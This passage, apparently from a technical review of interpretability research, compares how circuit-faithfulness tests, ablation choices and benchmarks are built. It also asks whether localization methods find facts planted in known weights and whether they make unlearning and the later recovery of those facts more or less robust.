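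"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the answer. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. But removing components at random exposed gaps in the simpler circuit more easily than in the full one. A researcher who looked only at faithfulness, or how closely a circuit's output matches the model's, would therefore have preferred the less complete explanation.

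### Four tests of the same circuit

Miller and colleagues list four ways to test a circuit, and isolating it is one of them. The tests differ in whether the researcher destroys or restores the signal, and whether this happens inside the circuit or in its complement (everything outside it). The table applies these tests to three possible circuits in the six-part model.

| Prompt | Intervention | Expected result | {R} | {A, R} | {A, B, R} |
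|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Corrupted values in the circuit | Behaviour disappears | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Corrupted | Clean values in the circuit | Behaviour appears | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Clean | Corrupted values in the complement | Behaviour remains | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Corrupted | Clean values in the complement | Behaviour stays absent | Fail | Fail | Pass |

As before, R alone passes when restored and fails when isolated. Miller and colleagues note that restoring a circuit lets the clean signal in through connections the circuit doesn't include, whereas ablating everything outside the circuit forces the signal through it. Only the last test shows that {A, R} leaves out B, because a clean B then brings the answer back on a corrupted prompt. Of the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues summarise, three restored the circuit, four ablated everything outside it,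 and none used the last test.

### Six choices behind one percentage

Miller and colleagues identify six choices that a researcher makes, knowingly or not, before getting a faithfulness score.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Heads and MLPs, the separate inputs of each head, neurons, or sparse features |
| Type of component | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, mean, or resampled |
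| Token positions | All positions, or only particular ones |
| Direction | Destroy the signal or restore it |
| Set | The circuit or its complement |

Ablating a node, such as a head, changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one later component receives. Edge ablation can therefore remove a head's connections outside the circuit and keep those inside it. No two of the seven studies made all six choices the same way.

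The original score of 87% came from replacing nodes with their means and treating token positions separately. Miller and colleagues varied this procedure on the same circuit.

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
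| Calculate the mean from more prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit in terms of edges and token positions, so the fairest test of their hypothesis ablates specific edges at specific positions. That test gave a median score well above 100%, so the circuit as they describe it produces a stronger preference than the full model does.

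The order of averaging can change the conclusion. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging the differences first gives (3 + 1)/(4 + 0.5) = 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%)/2 = 137.5%. The second method gives a lot of weight to prompts on which the model has almost no preference, because dividing by a number close to zero produces very large percentages.

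Scores also vary widely across prompts, even with a fixed method. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. The average may therefore look good because prompts where the circuit is far too strong offset others where it is far too weak. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

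### The ablation partly defines the task

Some of these choices have a right answer. A researcher who describes a circuit by its edges should test it by ablating edges, and the same goes for token positions. But there is no single right choice of replacement value. In the six-part model, {A, R} and {B, R} each score 100% when everything else takes its corrupted value, but 0% when everything else is set to zero, because N is then 0 too. Adding N to either circuit raises its score under zeroing to 100%.

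Neither result is a mistake, because zeroing tests the whole task, while resampling tests only the part that differs between the two prompts. Miller and colleagues make the same distinction for predicting names, where zeroing suits a researcher who wants to include the components that determine that the next word should be a name.

Whether a circuit needs a particular connection can depend on how the connection is ablated, even when researchers know exactly how the model works. The tool Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One compiled model calculates, at each position, what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. In this model, a connection from the input to an attention head carries the position of each token. Positions are the same on every prompt, so the circuit works without the connection if its value is resampled from another prompt, but not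 if the value is set to zero, which removes the position information.

Earlier researchers had graded three automatic circuit-finding methods against the zeroing version of the circuit. The methods relied on resampling, and all three seemed to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues graded them against the resampling version and made all three score edges, each recovered the circuit perfectly, both in this model and in another that reverses a sequence.

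Each ablation has a definite correct circuit in the compiled models, so these results don't make circuits arbitrary. But "the circuit for this task" is an incomplete description unless the researcher states which ablation they used, and scores from different procedures are not comparable.

### Many circuits with a perfect score

Even when the ablation method is fixed, more than one circuit may pass the test. Under resampling, {A, R} and {B, R} both score 100%, but they imply different locations for the stored fact. If an engineer relied on the first circuit and erased A, the model would still answer "Seattle".

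Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such ties in networks small enough that they could test every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time.

To explain a circuit, a researcher also has to specify what each neuron in it computes, which increases the number of possible explanations. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if the researcher counts anything above 0.3 as "on", but AND if the cut-off is 0.7. Méloux and colleagues kept only interpretations in which each neuron's function was consistent with those of the neurons feeding it, and still found an average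 of 535.8 interpretations per circuit.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

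These counts probably include many near-duplicates, because adding an idle connection to a perfect circuit usually gives another perfect circuit. Of the 24 perfect sets in the six-part model, only {A, R} and {B, R} contain no unnecessary parts. But choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, as Méloux and colleagues also argue. It would rule out {A, B, R} in the six-part model, which includes both stores.

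Their experiment tested circuits only for faithfulness. The completeness test would have rejected both {A, R} and {B, R}, and it might have eliminated many of the 85 circuits. The results therefore argue strongly against relying on faithfulness alone, but less strongly against stricter tests. The competing interpretations are harder to rule out, because the completeness test checks which parts belong to a circuit, not what each part computes.

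Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. But localization requires one, at least when the competing circuits place the same fact in different weights.

### Comparing a circuit with chance

If many circuits can score well, a researcher should check that a proposed one does better than chance. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for this and applied them to six published circuits. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

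- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should outscore the full model about as often as the model outscores the circuit.
- Independence: after the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path added to it.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
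|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Completing names | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outperforms the model, not by how much. A circuit that is always slightly weaker than the model therefore fails, while one that makes large errors in both directions could pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test detected no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real one.

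In their more lenient tests, Shi and colleagues compare a circuit with 100 random ones. The name-completion circuit reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. This is good evidence that the circuit is not an arbitrary selection, although the result may partly reflect how easily a random circuit leaves out something essential. Shi and colleagues could also remove about 20% of the name-completion circuit's connections, and about half of those in the circuit for choosing a later year, without making either circuit less faithful.

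For these two circuits, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone when the researchers used replacement values from prompts with swapped words. This didn't happen when they used zeros. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality, especially when swapped-word prompts supply the values.

### Fixing the task in advance

If the ablation helps define the task, researchers can agree on both before they compare methods. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, present a benchmark that does this. It has four tasks: completing names, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Each prompt comes with a fixed altered prompt that supplies the replacement values. The benchmark measures faithfulness as

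f = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

where m is the logit difference between the right answers to the original and altered prompts, and "nothing" is the model with every component ablated.

Subtracting this baseline is useful because a fully ablated model may not score at chance. On a task about which sport an athlete plays, Miller and colleagues found that replacing all activations with averages left accuracy at about 33%, which is chance among three sports. Replacing them with activations from another prompt gave 0%, because that prompt always named an athlete from a different sport.

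MIB compares methods for finding circuits instead of individual circuits. Each method ranks the model's connections, and the benchmark measures f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. It then calculates two scores:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size. Higher is better, and a circuit can gain by outperforming the model.
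- The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line f = 1. Lower is better, and a circuit loses by being either weaker or stronger than the model.

Leaving out the heads that make the right answer less likely can therefore improve the first score and worsen the second. Mueller and colleagues argue that the first score suits researchers who want to find the components that support a behaviour, and the second suits those who want to explain everything the model does on the task.

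In their own comparison, edge attribution with integrated gradients did best on average. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the benchmark. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. The table compares leading entries on name completion.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen-2.5 |
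|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | – | – |
| Edge attribution with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Hybrid-Ens | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Selection of stable edges | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Isolating Path Effects | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

Hybrid-Ens averages three kinds of gradient score with the results of a method that learns which edges to prune. The method in the fourth row discards edges whose effects change sign between samples of the data, then solves an optimisation problem to choose among the rest. Isolating Path Effects, which scores entire routes from input to output, did well in GPT-2 small but poorly in Qwen.

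The small distances tell us little about small circuits because the area depends mostly on large ones. Random scores get a distance of about 0.75 because a random circuit recovers almost nothing even with half of the edges. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with up to 2% of the edges and everything from 5% upwards, its distance would still be only about 0.03, similar to the best methods. In GPT-2 small, 2% is about 650 edges, far more than a person could easily interpret.

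Circuits can have a high CPR because they contain components that support the right answer, without reproducing the model's behaviour. A score of 2.43 means that, averaged over circuit size, the circuits favoured the right answer more than twice as strongly as the model did.

Agreeing on an ablation also gives an advantage to methods that use it, as Mueller and colleagues expected. In GPT-2 small, edge attribution had a distance of 0.03 when it used values from the altered prompts, as their benchmark does, and 0.28 when it used averages. The benchmark makes comparisons fair for one definition of the task, but it can't show that this is the definition a researcher needs.

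A good distance also doesn't guarantee that a method finds the right edges. Patching edges one at a time had a distance of 0.02 in GPT-2 small. In a separate model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit, the same method ranked the true edges worse than random scores did (0.28 against 0.44, where 1 is perfect). They ran this slow method on fewer examples, which may explain part of the failure.

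### Running one task on another task's circuit

A circuit may be sufficient for one task because it contains machinery that would be sufficient for many. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, tested this by running each task on the circuits for other tasks. To test task A on the circuit for task B, they gave the model a clean prompt from A and let only B's edges carry clean values. All the other edges carried values from A's corrupted prompt. The score is the average over prompts of

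[m(A's prompt on B's circuit) − m(A's corrupted prompt)] / [m(A's clean prompt) − m(A's corrupted prompt)]

They divided this by the score of A's own circuit. Only the choice of edges comes from task B.

One study compared circuits for ten tasks in five models, mostly building each circuit from the top 2.5% of edges ranked by edge attribution with integrated gradients. The circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" each worked well on the other's task. A third task asked the model to spell out the same expressions instead of calculating them. Its circuit overlapped much less with the calculation circuit, so the circuits did not simply reflect the wording of the prompt.

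Arithmetic circuits mostly failed on tasks about grammar or word meaning, and vice versa. This held even for two tasks about structure, finding the first operation in "6 + 2 * 5" and finding the main word in a phrase. Some pairs of circuits shared few edges but still worked on each other's tasks, perhaps because those few edges account for much of the circuits' performance. Counting shared edges can therefore make two circuits look more independent than they are.

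Circuit size affected these results too. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for spelling out expressions could also do a fair amount of arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues suspected that the circuit included unnecessary edges because its size was fixed. In Qwen3-8B, they used the smallest circuit that scored at least 0.85 on its own task. The spelling circuits then did worse on other tasks, and arithmetic and language separated more clearly.

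The results support separate circuits for what *varies* within each task, but they don't rule out shared components. In the earlier extension of the six-part model, the Space Needle and Louvre circuits both depend on N, but resampling doesn't require either circuit to include N, so they would look entirely separate. Kisako and colleagues also used only one method to find circuits, and their main experiments scored only the first token of each answer.

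### Models trained to have small circuits

All these tests are attempts to extract a circuit from a model whose computations may not separate neatly. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained models whose computations should be easier to separate. They forced most of the weights to be zero during training, leaving about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the model is less able to spread one concept over many components.

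They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could reach a target level of performance, replacing everything outside it with averages from the general training data. This removes more information than using averages from the task's own prompts, so a component that is constant on the task but varies in other code may have to be in the circuit.

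Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in comparable ordinary models at the same level of performance. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

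Gao and colleagues found that a circuit could do its task with everything else ablated, and that ablating the circuit severely damaged the model's performance. Together, the tests are stricter than a faithfulness score alone, but a circuit can pass both while missing a duplicate, as {A, R} would under resampling. In a few cases, the researchers removed apparently redundant parts by hand and strengthened the remaining ones to compensate. This makes a circuit easier to read, but it would also merge A and B into one store.

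The researchers' measure of sufficiency differs slightly from faithfulness because it tests whether the circuit does the task well, not whether it matches the full model's output. After pruning, they also adjusted the scale and offset of the circuit's output, a step they are unsure is justified. They acknowledge that replacing components with averages is an imperfect test and recommend a form of causal scrubbing, which tests whether each part computes what it is supposed to. For example, if a node supposedly detects only whether a number is even, replacing its activation with one from another even number should not change the output.

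The best support for Gao and colleagues' explanations comes from predictions about the unpruned models. One circuit averages a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text, and the result determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. It did, and long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite mistake, two brackets where one was needed.

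Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so the researchers do not expect the approach to produce frontier models. As a partial solution, they trained sparse models alongside an ordinary model, with learned maps between the sparse and ordinary activations. When they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became more likely to use a single quotation mark. This shows that the mapped change can control the answer, but not that the ordinary model uses the same circuit.

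Sparsity may also make it easier to study weights directly. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, unlike the weights in ordinary models. But one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each, so its role in a single task may be only part of what it does.

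## Tests on information planted in known weights

Researchers have no ground truth for where an ordinary language model stores a fact. They can compare one localization method with another, but Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that this is circular, because a good score shows only that the two methods agree. In the six-part model, resampling one part at a time and attribution patching on the clean prompt both give R a score of 1 and every other part 0, so they agree perfectly, but both miss the two parts that store the fact.

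Researchers can avoid the circularity by choosing the location first. They pick a set of weights, then train the model on new information while letting only those weights change. In the simplest form of training, each step is

new weight = old weight − learning rate × mask × gradient

where the mask is 1 for the chosen weights and 0 for all others. Whatever the model learns this way must come from changes to the chosen weights. The answer key therefore concerns storage, the sense of location that patching and ablation can't establish. If someone trained a new fact into A and B, the key would list A and B but not R, however strongly R affects the answer.

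### One new sentence at a time

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) carried out the first systematic test of this kind in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* They used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and models trained on older data. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model, chose 1% or 0.1% of its MLP neurons at random, and trained only the vectors those neurons write to the residual stream. They stopped once the model had memorised the sentence almost perfectly.

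Each localization method then had to name the neurons. Chang and colleagues tested five:

- Zero-out ablates one neuron at a time and measures how much worse the model predicts the sentence.
- Integrated gradients scores neurons by their average slope, much as in the search for knowledge neurons.
- Activations multiplies each neuron's activity by the length of the vector it writes.
- Slimming learns a mask over all the neurons together, with a penalty that pushes the mask towards zero wherever the model can still recite the sentence.
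- Hard Concrete does the same but pushes each mask value towards exactly 0 or 1.

The score is recall, the percentage of planted neurons that a method selects. In this table, each method selects as many neurons as the researchers planted.

| Method | GPT-2 XL, 1% planted | GPT-2 XL, 0.1% planted | Pythia-2.8B, 1% planted | Pythia-2.8B, 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 29.7 | 47.5 | 34.3 | 48.5 |
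| Slimming | 19.3 | 35.4 | 37.0 | 48.3 |
| Zero-out | 4.1 | 14.3 | 10.6 | 16.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.3 | 13.8 | 11.6 | 18.0 |
| Activations | 2.1 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 21.6 |
| Random choice | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Every method does better than chance, so localization methods do detect something about where information is stored. But even the best one misses more than half of the planted neurons in this test. Hard Concrete does much better when it can select five times as many neurons as the researchers planted. With 0.1% of neurons planted, it finds between 68% and 94% of them, depending on the model.

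Chang and colleagues think the learned masks outperform the other methods because they are learned over many neurons at once, while the other methods score each neuron separately. In the six-part model, zeroing single parts finds neither store. A mask that keeps as few parts as possible while preserving the output would keep R, N and either A or B. It would find one store and miss the other, because the model needs only one to recite the fact.

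The answer key may also be too generous. Chang and colleagues concede that some of the neurons they trained may contribute little to the memory, in which case a method that leaves them out is right and still loses points. This may be why recall rises when they plant the sentence in fewer neurons, even though guessing gets ten times harder. (They didn't test causal tracing, and because they planted sentences only in MLPs, the results say nothing about finding information in attention heads.)

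### Deleting text the model had already memorised

A method that finds planted sentences might still fail on text that the model learned in ordinary training. For a second benchmark, Chang and colleagues collected passages that models could already reproduce, including 505 for each of two Pythia models. They set to zero the neurons that a method identified as responsible for one passage. They then measured how many tokens the model still predicted correctly, both in that passage and in all the other memorised passages, which the deletion should not affect.

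The table shows the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing 0.5% of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B.

| Method | Target passage | Other memorised passages |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activations | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random choice | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Hard Concrete made the model forget 57.7% of the target's tokens, but it also did the most damage to other passages. Integrated gradients deleted less but was more selective, doing about seven points of intended damage for each unintended point, compared with about four for Hard Concrete.

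In GPT-2 XL, the unintended damage tended to affect related memories. Deleting one mailing address hurt the model's memory of other addresses, and there was similar confusion among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The method may have failed to separate these memories, or the model may use the same neurons for all of them. If it does, no method could delete one address without damaging others, and that address has no storage location separate from theirs.

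Chang and colleagues also removed the same number of neurons from a single layer of GPT-2 XL instead of across 47 layers. This erased much less of the target, except in the lowest layer they tested, where it damaged every passage. Memorised text in this model therefore seems to be spread over many layers.

The two benchmarks rank the methods in roughly the same order. This suggests that deletion results partly reflect where information is stored, which is encouraging for researchers who can only test by deletion. Chang and colleagues argue that deletion is a better check than editing because switching neurons off gives a researcher little freedom to build something new, whereas an edit can succeed in a place where the information isn't stored. But part of the agreement may arise because the learned masks choose neurons by what happens when the others are set to zero, and the deletion benchmark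 also scores them by zeroing neurons.

### Unlearning in the right place and in the wrong one

People who want to remove private or dangerous information from a model usually retrain it instead of switching neurons off. This is called unlearning, and many recent methods first locate the information, then retrain only the weights they identified. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether locating the information first helps.

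Lee and colleagues tried to make two models forget a tenth of TOFU, a dataset of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. Three localization methods each selected 10% of the MLP neurons' output vectors, and the researchers compared these selections with random ones of the same size. They used two scores. The first is the area under a curve of forgetting against retention as unlearning proceeds. The second is measured when the model's general ability has fallen to 95% of its original level, and is closer to zero the more the model behaves as if it had never seen the data.

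| Vectors retrained | Llama-3.1-8B, area | Llama-3.1-8B, at 95% | OLMo2-7B, area | OLMo2-7B, at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

The random selections do best in every column, sometimes by very little. Lee and colleagues had to adapt MemFlex and WAGLE to score whole vectors, which may have weakened those methods. The methods may also have picked the wrong vectors. To rule that out, they planted the information themselves.

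1. They trained a model on the 3,600 questions it was supposed to keep. This is the ideal result of unlearning, a model that never saw the rest.
2. They chose 10% of the vectors at random and trained only those on the other 400 questions.
3. They tried to unlearn the 400 questions, either by retraining the vectors that held them or by retraining a different random 10%.

The true region gave no clear advantage. Across 16 comparisons (four unlearning objectives, two models and two scores), the p-values ranged from 0.31 to 0.72. Each comparison used only five random seeds, so high p-values alone would be weak evidence that the regions are equally good. The average areas are stronger evidence, since they lay between 0.44 and 0.64 and the two regions never differed by more than 0.007. The scores at 95% of general ability are much noisier and could hide a modest difference.

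One explanation is that unlearning objectives measure only the model's answers, so they provide little guidance on how to change the right weights. Lee and colleagues therefore tried to make the outputs of every MLP layer match those of the ideal model. Retraining the wrong region achieved this about as well as retraining the right one.

The six-part model shows how an edit in the wrong place can still score well. Suppose we want the model to stop answering "Seattle". We could set A and B to 0, which removes the fact. Or we could train E to output −1 on prompts about the Space Needle, which gives 1 × 1 − 1 = 0 and leaves other landmarks alone. Both edits get perfect scores for forgetting and retention. But after the second edit, A and B still hold the fact, so if later training weakens E from −1 to −0.4, the output rises to 0.6.

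### Personal data planted in six groups of weights

The difference between removing facts from the weights and only hiding them matters to anyone who releases a model that other people can retrain. Deeb and Roger proposed testing for it by retraining an unlearned model on some of the facts it was meant to forget and checking whether the others come back. The facts must be independent, so that nobody could guess the second group from the first. If the second group returns, those facts were probably still in the weights.

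Boglioni and colleagues combined planted data with a recovery test. They took 1,200 synthetic profiles from an existing dataset, with details such as email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. They divided the profiles into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights, chosen individually across the attention and MLP layers. With 1% or 2%, the models did not memorise enough. They then continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Text about a profile could change only the weights assigned to its group, while ordinary text could change all the weights. They designated three groups to be forgotten and three to be kept.

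Boglioni and colleagues measure an unlearning method's precision by whether it changes the planted weights more than the others. Their measure is an AUC (area under a curve), the probability that a random weight from the forget groups gets a higher score for change than a random weight from outside them. A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. They calculated several versions of the score and reported whichever favoured the method most.

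They tested AlphaEdit (a descendant of ROME and MEMIT), MemFlex, and SimNPO, which retrains the whole model without locating anything. They compared these with OracleGrad, which is given the location of the planted information and can change only those weights. The table gives the results for email addresses in the smaller model.

| Method | AUC | Tokens still correct, addresses to forget | Tokens still correct, details to keep |
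|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% |

The existing methods barely did better than chance, with no AUC above 0.516 for any type of data in either model. SimNPO still removed most of the addresses. In the larger model, MemFlex removed them as completely as OracleGrad did, again with an AUC of 0.500, but the model then gave almost no probability to the answers it was meant to keep. A method can therefore stop a model from giving an answer even when its changes are not concentrated in the weights that hold that answer.

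An AUC near 0.5 may understate how well a method localizes. The three forget groups cover 15% of the weights open to planting, and they hold many details besides the ones under test. Suppose only a tenth of the weights in these groups hold the email addresses, and a perfect method changes exactly that tenth. The changed weights rank above every weight outside the groups, and the other nine tenths tie with the outside weights, so the AUC is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. AlphaEdit is at a further disadvantage because it can edit only a few MLP matrices. But when Boglioni and colleagues measured precision within the matrices that AlphaEdit and MemFlex can edit, it was no better.

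OracleGrad's 0.915 is not an achievement either, as the paper acknowledges, because the method was given the information's location. The recovery test is more informative. It retrained each unlearned model on other personal data and checked how many of the supposedly forgotten profiles the model would then reveal. For email addresses, the AlphaEdit and MemFlex models leaked many, the SimNPO model fewer and the OracleGrad model the fewest.

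The results for the other fields are less clear. On phone and licence numbers, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as OracleGrad did, despite its poor precision. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model, which Boglioni and colleagues treat as an isolated exception. SimNPO may have resisted recovery in the larger model because it damaged the model's general ability to answer questions. It lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad never lowered them by more than 1.5 points.

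### Whether the two planted tests conflict

Lee and colleagues found that the true location makes no difference, while Boglioni and colleagues concluded that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. The studies differ in nearly everything that might explain their different conclusions.

| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted in | 10% of the vectors MLP neurons write | 5% of single weights for each of six groups |
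| Other weights during planting | Frozen | Still learning from ordinary text |
| Comparison | One objective, right or wrong region | Several methods, only one given the location |
| Evidence | Forgetting and retention | The same, plus recovery after retraining |

The last row alone could reconcile the two results. If location matters only for lasting erasure, as when E masks a fact that A and B still hold, Lee and colleagues would see no difference in the model's answers, but Boglioni and colleagues would see one after retraining.

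LACUNA doesn't show this, though it is plausible, because OracleGrad differs from the other methods in how it trains as well as in which weights it changes. It raises the model's error on the data to forget while lowering it on the data to keep. MemFlex does much the same, but it balances the two aims differently and makes 20 passes through the data instead of 200, while SimNPO and AlphaEdit use other objectives. Boglioni and colleagues report no random-site control, in which the same objective would act on an equal number of randomly chosen weights outside the planted groups. If such a control resisted recovery as well as OracleGrad did, the explanation would be the way OracleGrad trains or the fact that it changes only 15% of the weights. The control would be easy to build, since 70% of the weights available for planting belong to no group.

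*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) shows, in experiments partly run on LACUNA, that a researcher can identify the planted site accurately and still not know which weights are best to retrain. The best choice depended on the unlearning objective and the type of data. The paper concludes that localization isn't enough to decide where to intervene, not that it is useless.

*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) made a stricter comparison in image classifiers. It tested SalUn, which retrains the weights with the largest gradients for the class to be forgotten, against random sets of the same size. It measured how much of the class remained in the model's internal representations rather than relying on the final answer. On a dataset with ten image classes, the two methods differed by 0.6 percentage points, and an equivalence test found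 them equivalent (p < 0.001), which is better evidence of a tie than a high p-value in a test for a difference. The result is evidence against using gradients to choose weights. But nobody planted the classes, so their true location is unknown, and the test can't show whether retraining the weights there would work better than retraining random ones.

Suppression and erasure may also be matters of degree. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) blended the weights of an original model and its unlearned version in different proportions. Moving towards the unlearned version, the wording of the forgotten text disappeared first, and deeper measures of forgetting improved only later. A weak dose of unlearning may therefore hide an answer that a stronger dose would remove. (The blends lie on a straight line between two models, which is not the path that training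 took, so "first" refers to distance and not to time.)

### Looking facts up and reading them out

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) made the missing comparison in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, but with ordinary facts rather than planted ones, so the correct location was not known in advance. They removed facts by training equal numbers of parameters in different places, then tried to recover the facts. They distinguish two kinds of site. The first consists of components that output-tracing methods, such as causal tracing and attribution patching, select for their effect on the answer. The second consists of fact-lookup sites, the MLPs that first add a fact to the representation of the subject, before later components read it out.

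This is the difference between A and R, and output effects can't reveal it. Guo and colleagues looked instead at intermediate states. For athletes and their sports, they trained probes at every layer and chose the layers where the probes quickly became accurate. For a more varied set of facts, they used path patching twice, first to find the components that write the answer directly to the output, and then to find the MLPs that contribute most through those components. In the six-part model, the same search would find R first and then A and B.

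In one experiment, researchers edited three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to give the wrong sport for selected athletes. They compared edits at lookup sites, where the model is thought to retrieve the fact, with edits at other sites, including sites found by causal tracing, random components and random MLPs. Edits at every kind of site worked on prompts like those used in training, but only edits at lookup sites carried over well to multiple-choice questions, scoring more than 40 points above the alternatives. After retraining on half of the edited athletes, models edited at causal-tracing sites recovered up to 63% of the original answers for the other half, compared with about 20% for models edited at lookup sites.

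This is the best evidence so far that location can affect whether knowledge comes back, but it is limited to one task. On the others, facts came back too easily or hardly at all whichever site was edited, and when Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every basketball player at once, most sites did about equally well. Their lookup sites are bands of MLPs at a particular depth, so part of the benefit might come from the depth. Random MLPs don't control for this, but a neighbouring band of the same size would.

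They also report that probes could still read the original sport from the early layers after edits at output-tracing sites, with peak accuracy near 100%, and were least able to read it after edits at lookup sites. This is weaker evidence for their account than the recovery test, because probes had helped to choose the lookup layers, and editing the layers where probes become accurate is likely to reduce that accuracy.

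Guo and colleagues present their results as a reply to Hase and colleagues, whose evidence that localization doesn't help editing came from causal tracing. The reply partly succeeds. If causal tracing often favours relays, its failure to predict good edits is weak evidence against methods that look for the source. But the reply doesn't explain why Lee and colleagues saw no benefit from giving unlearning the exact source, though they measured a different outcome.

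### Concept vectors

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) check the weights of ordinary models directly in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*. Each MLP neuron writes a fixed vector to the residual stream, and projecting that vector onto the model's vocabulary shows which words it promotes. When most of those words belong to one concept, such as a particular novel, they call the vector a concept vector. Their website, *ConceptVectors Benchmark*, describes 285 such concepts in LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, and reports that disrupting a concept's vector strongly affects answers about that concept but has little effect on unrelated answers.

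Existing unlearning methods mostly stopped the model from using these vectors and hardly changed the vectors themselves, just as an edit to R would leave A and B untouched. Ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made it harder for an adversary to extract.

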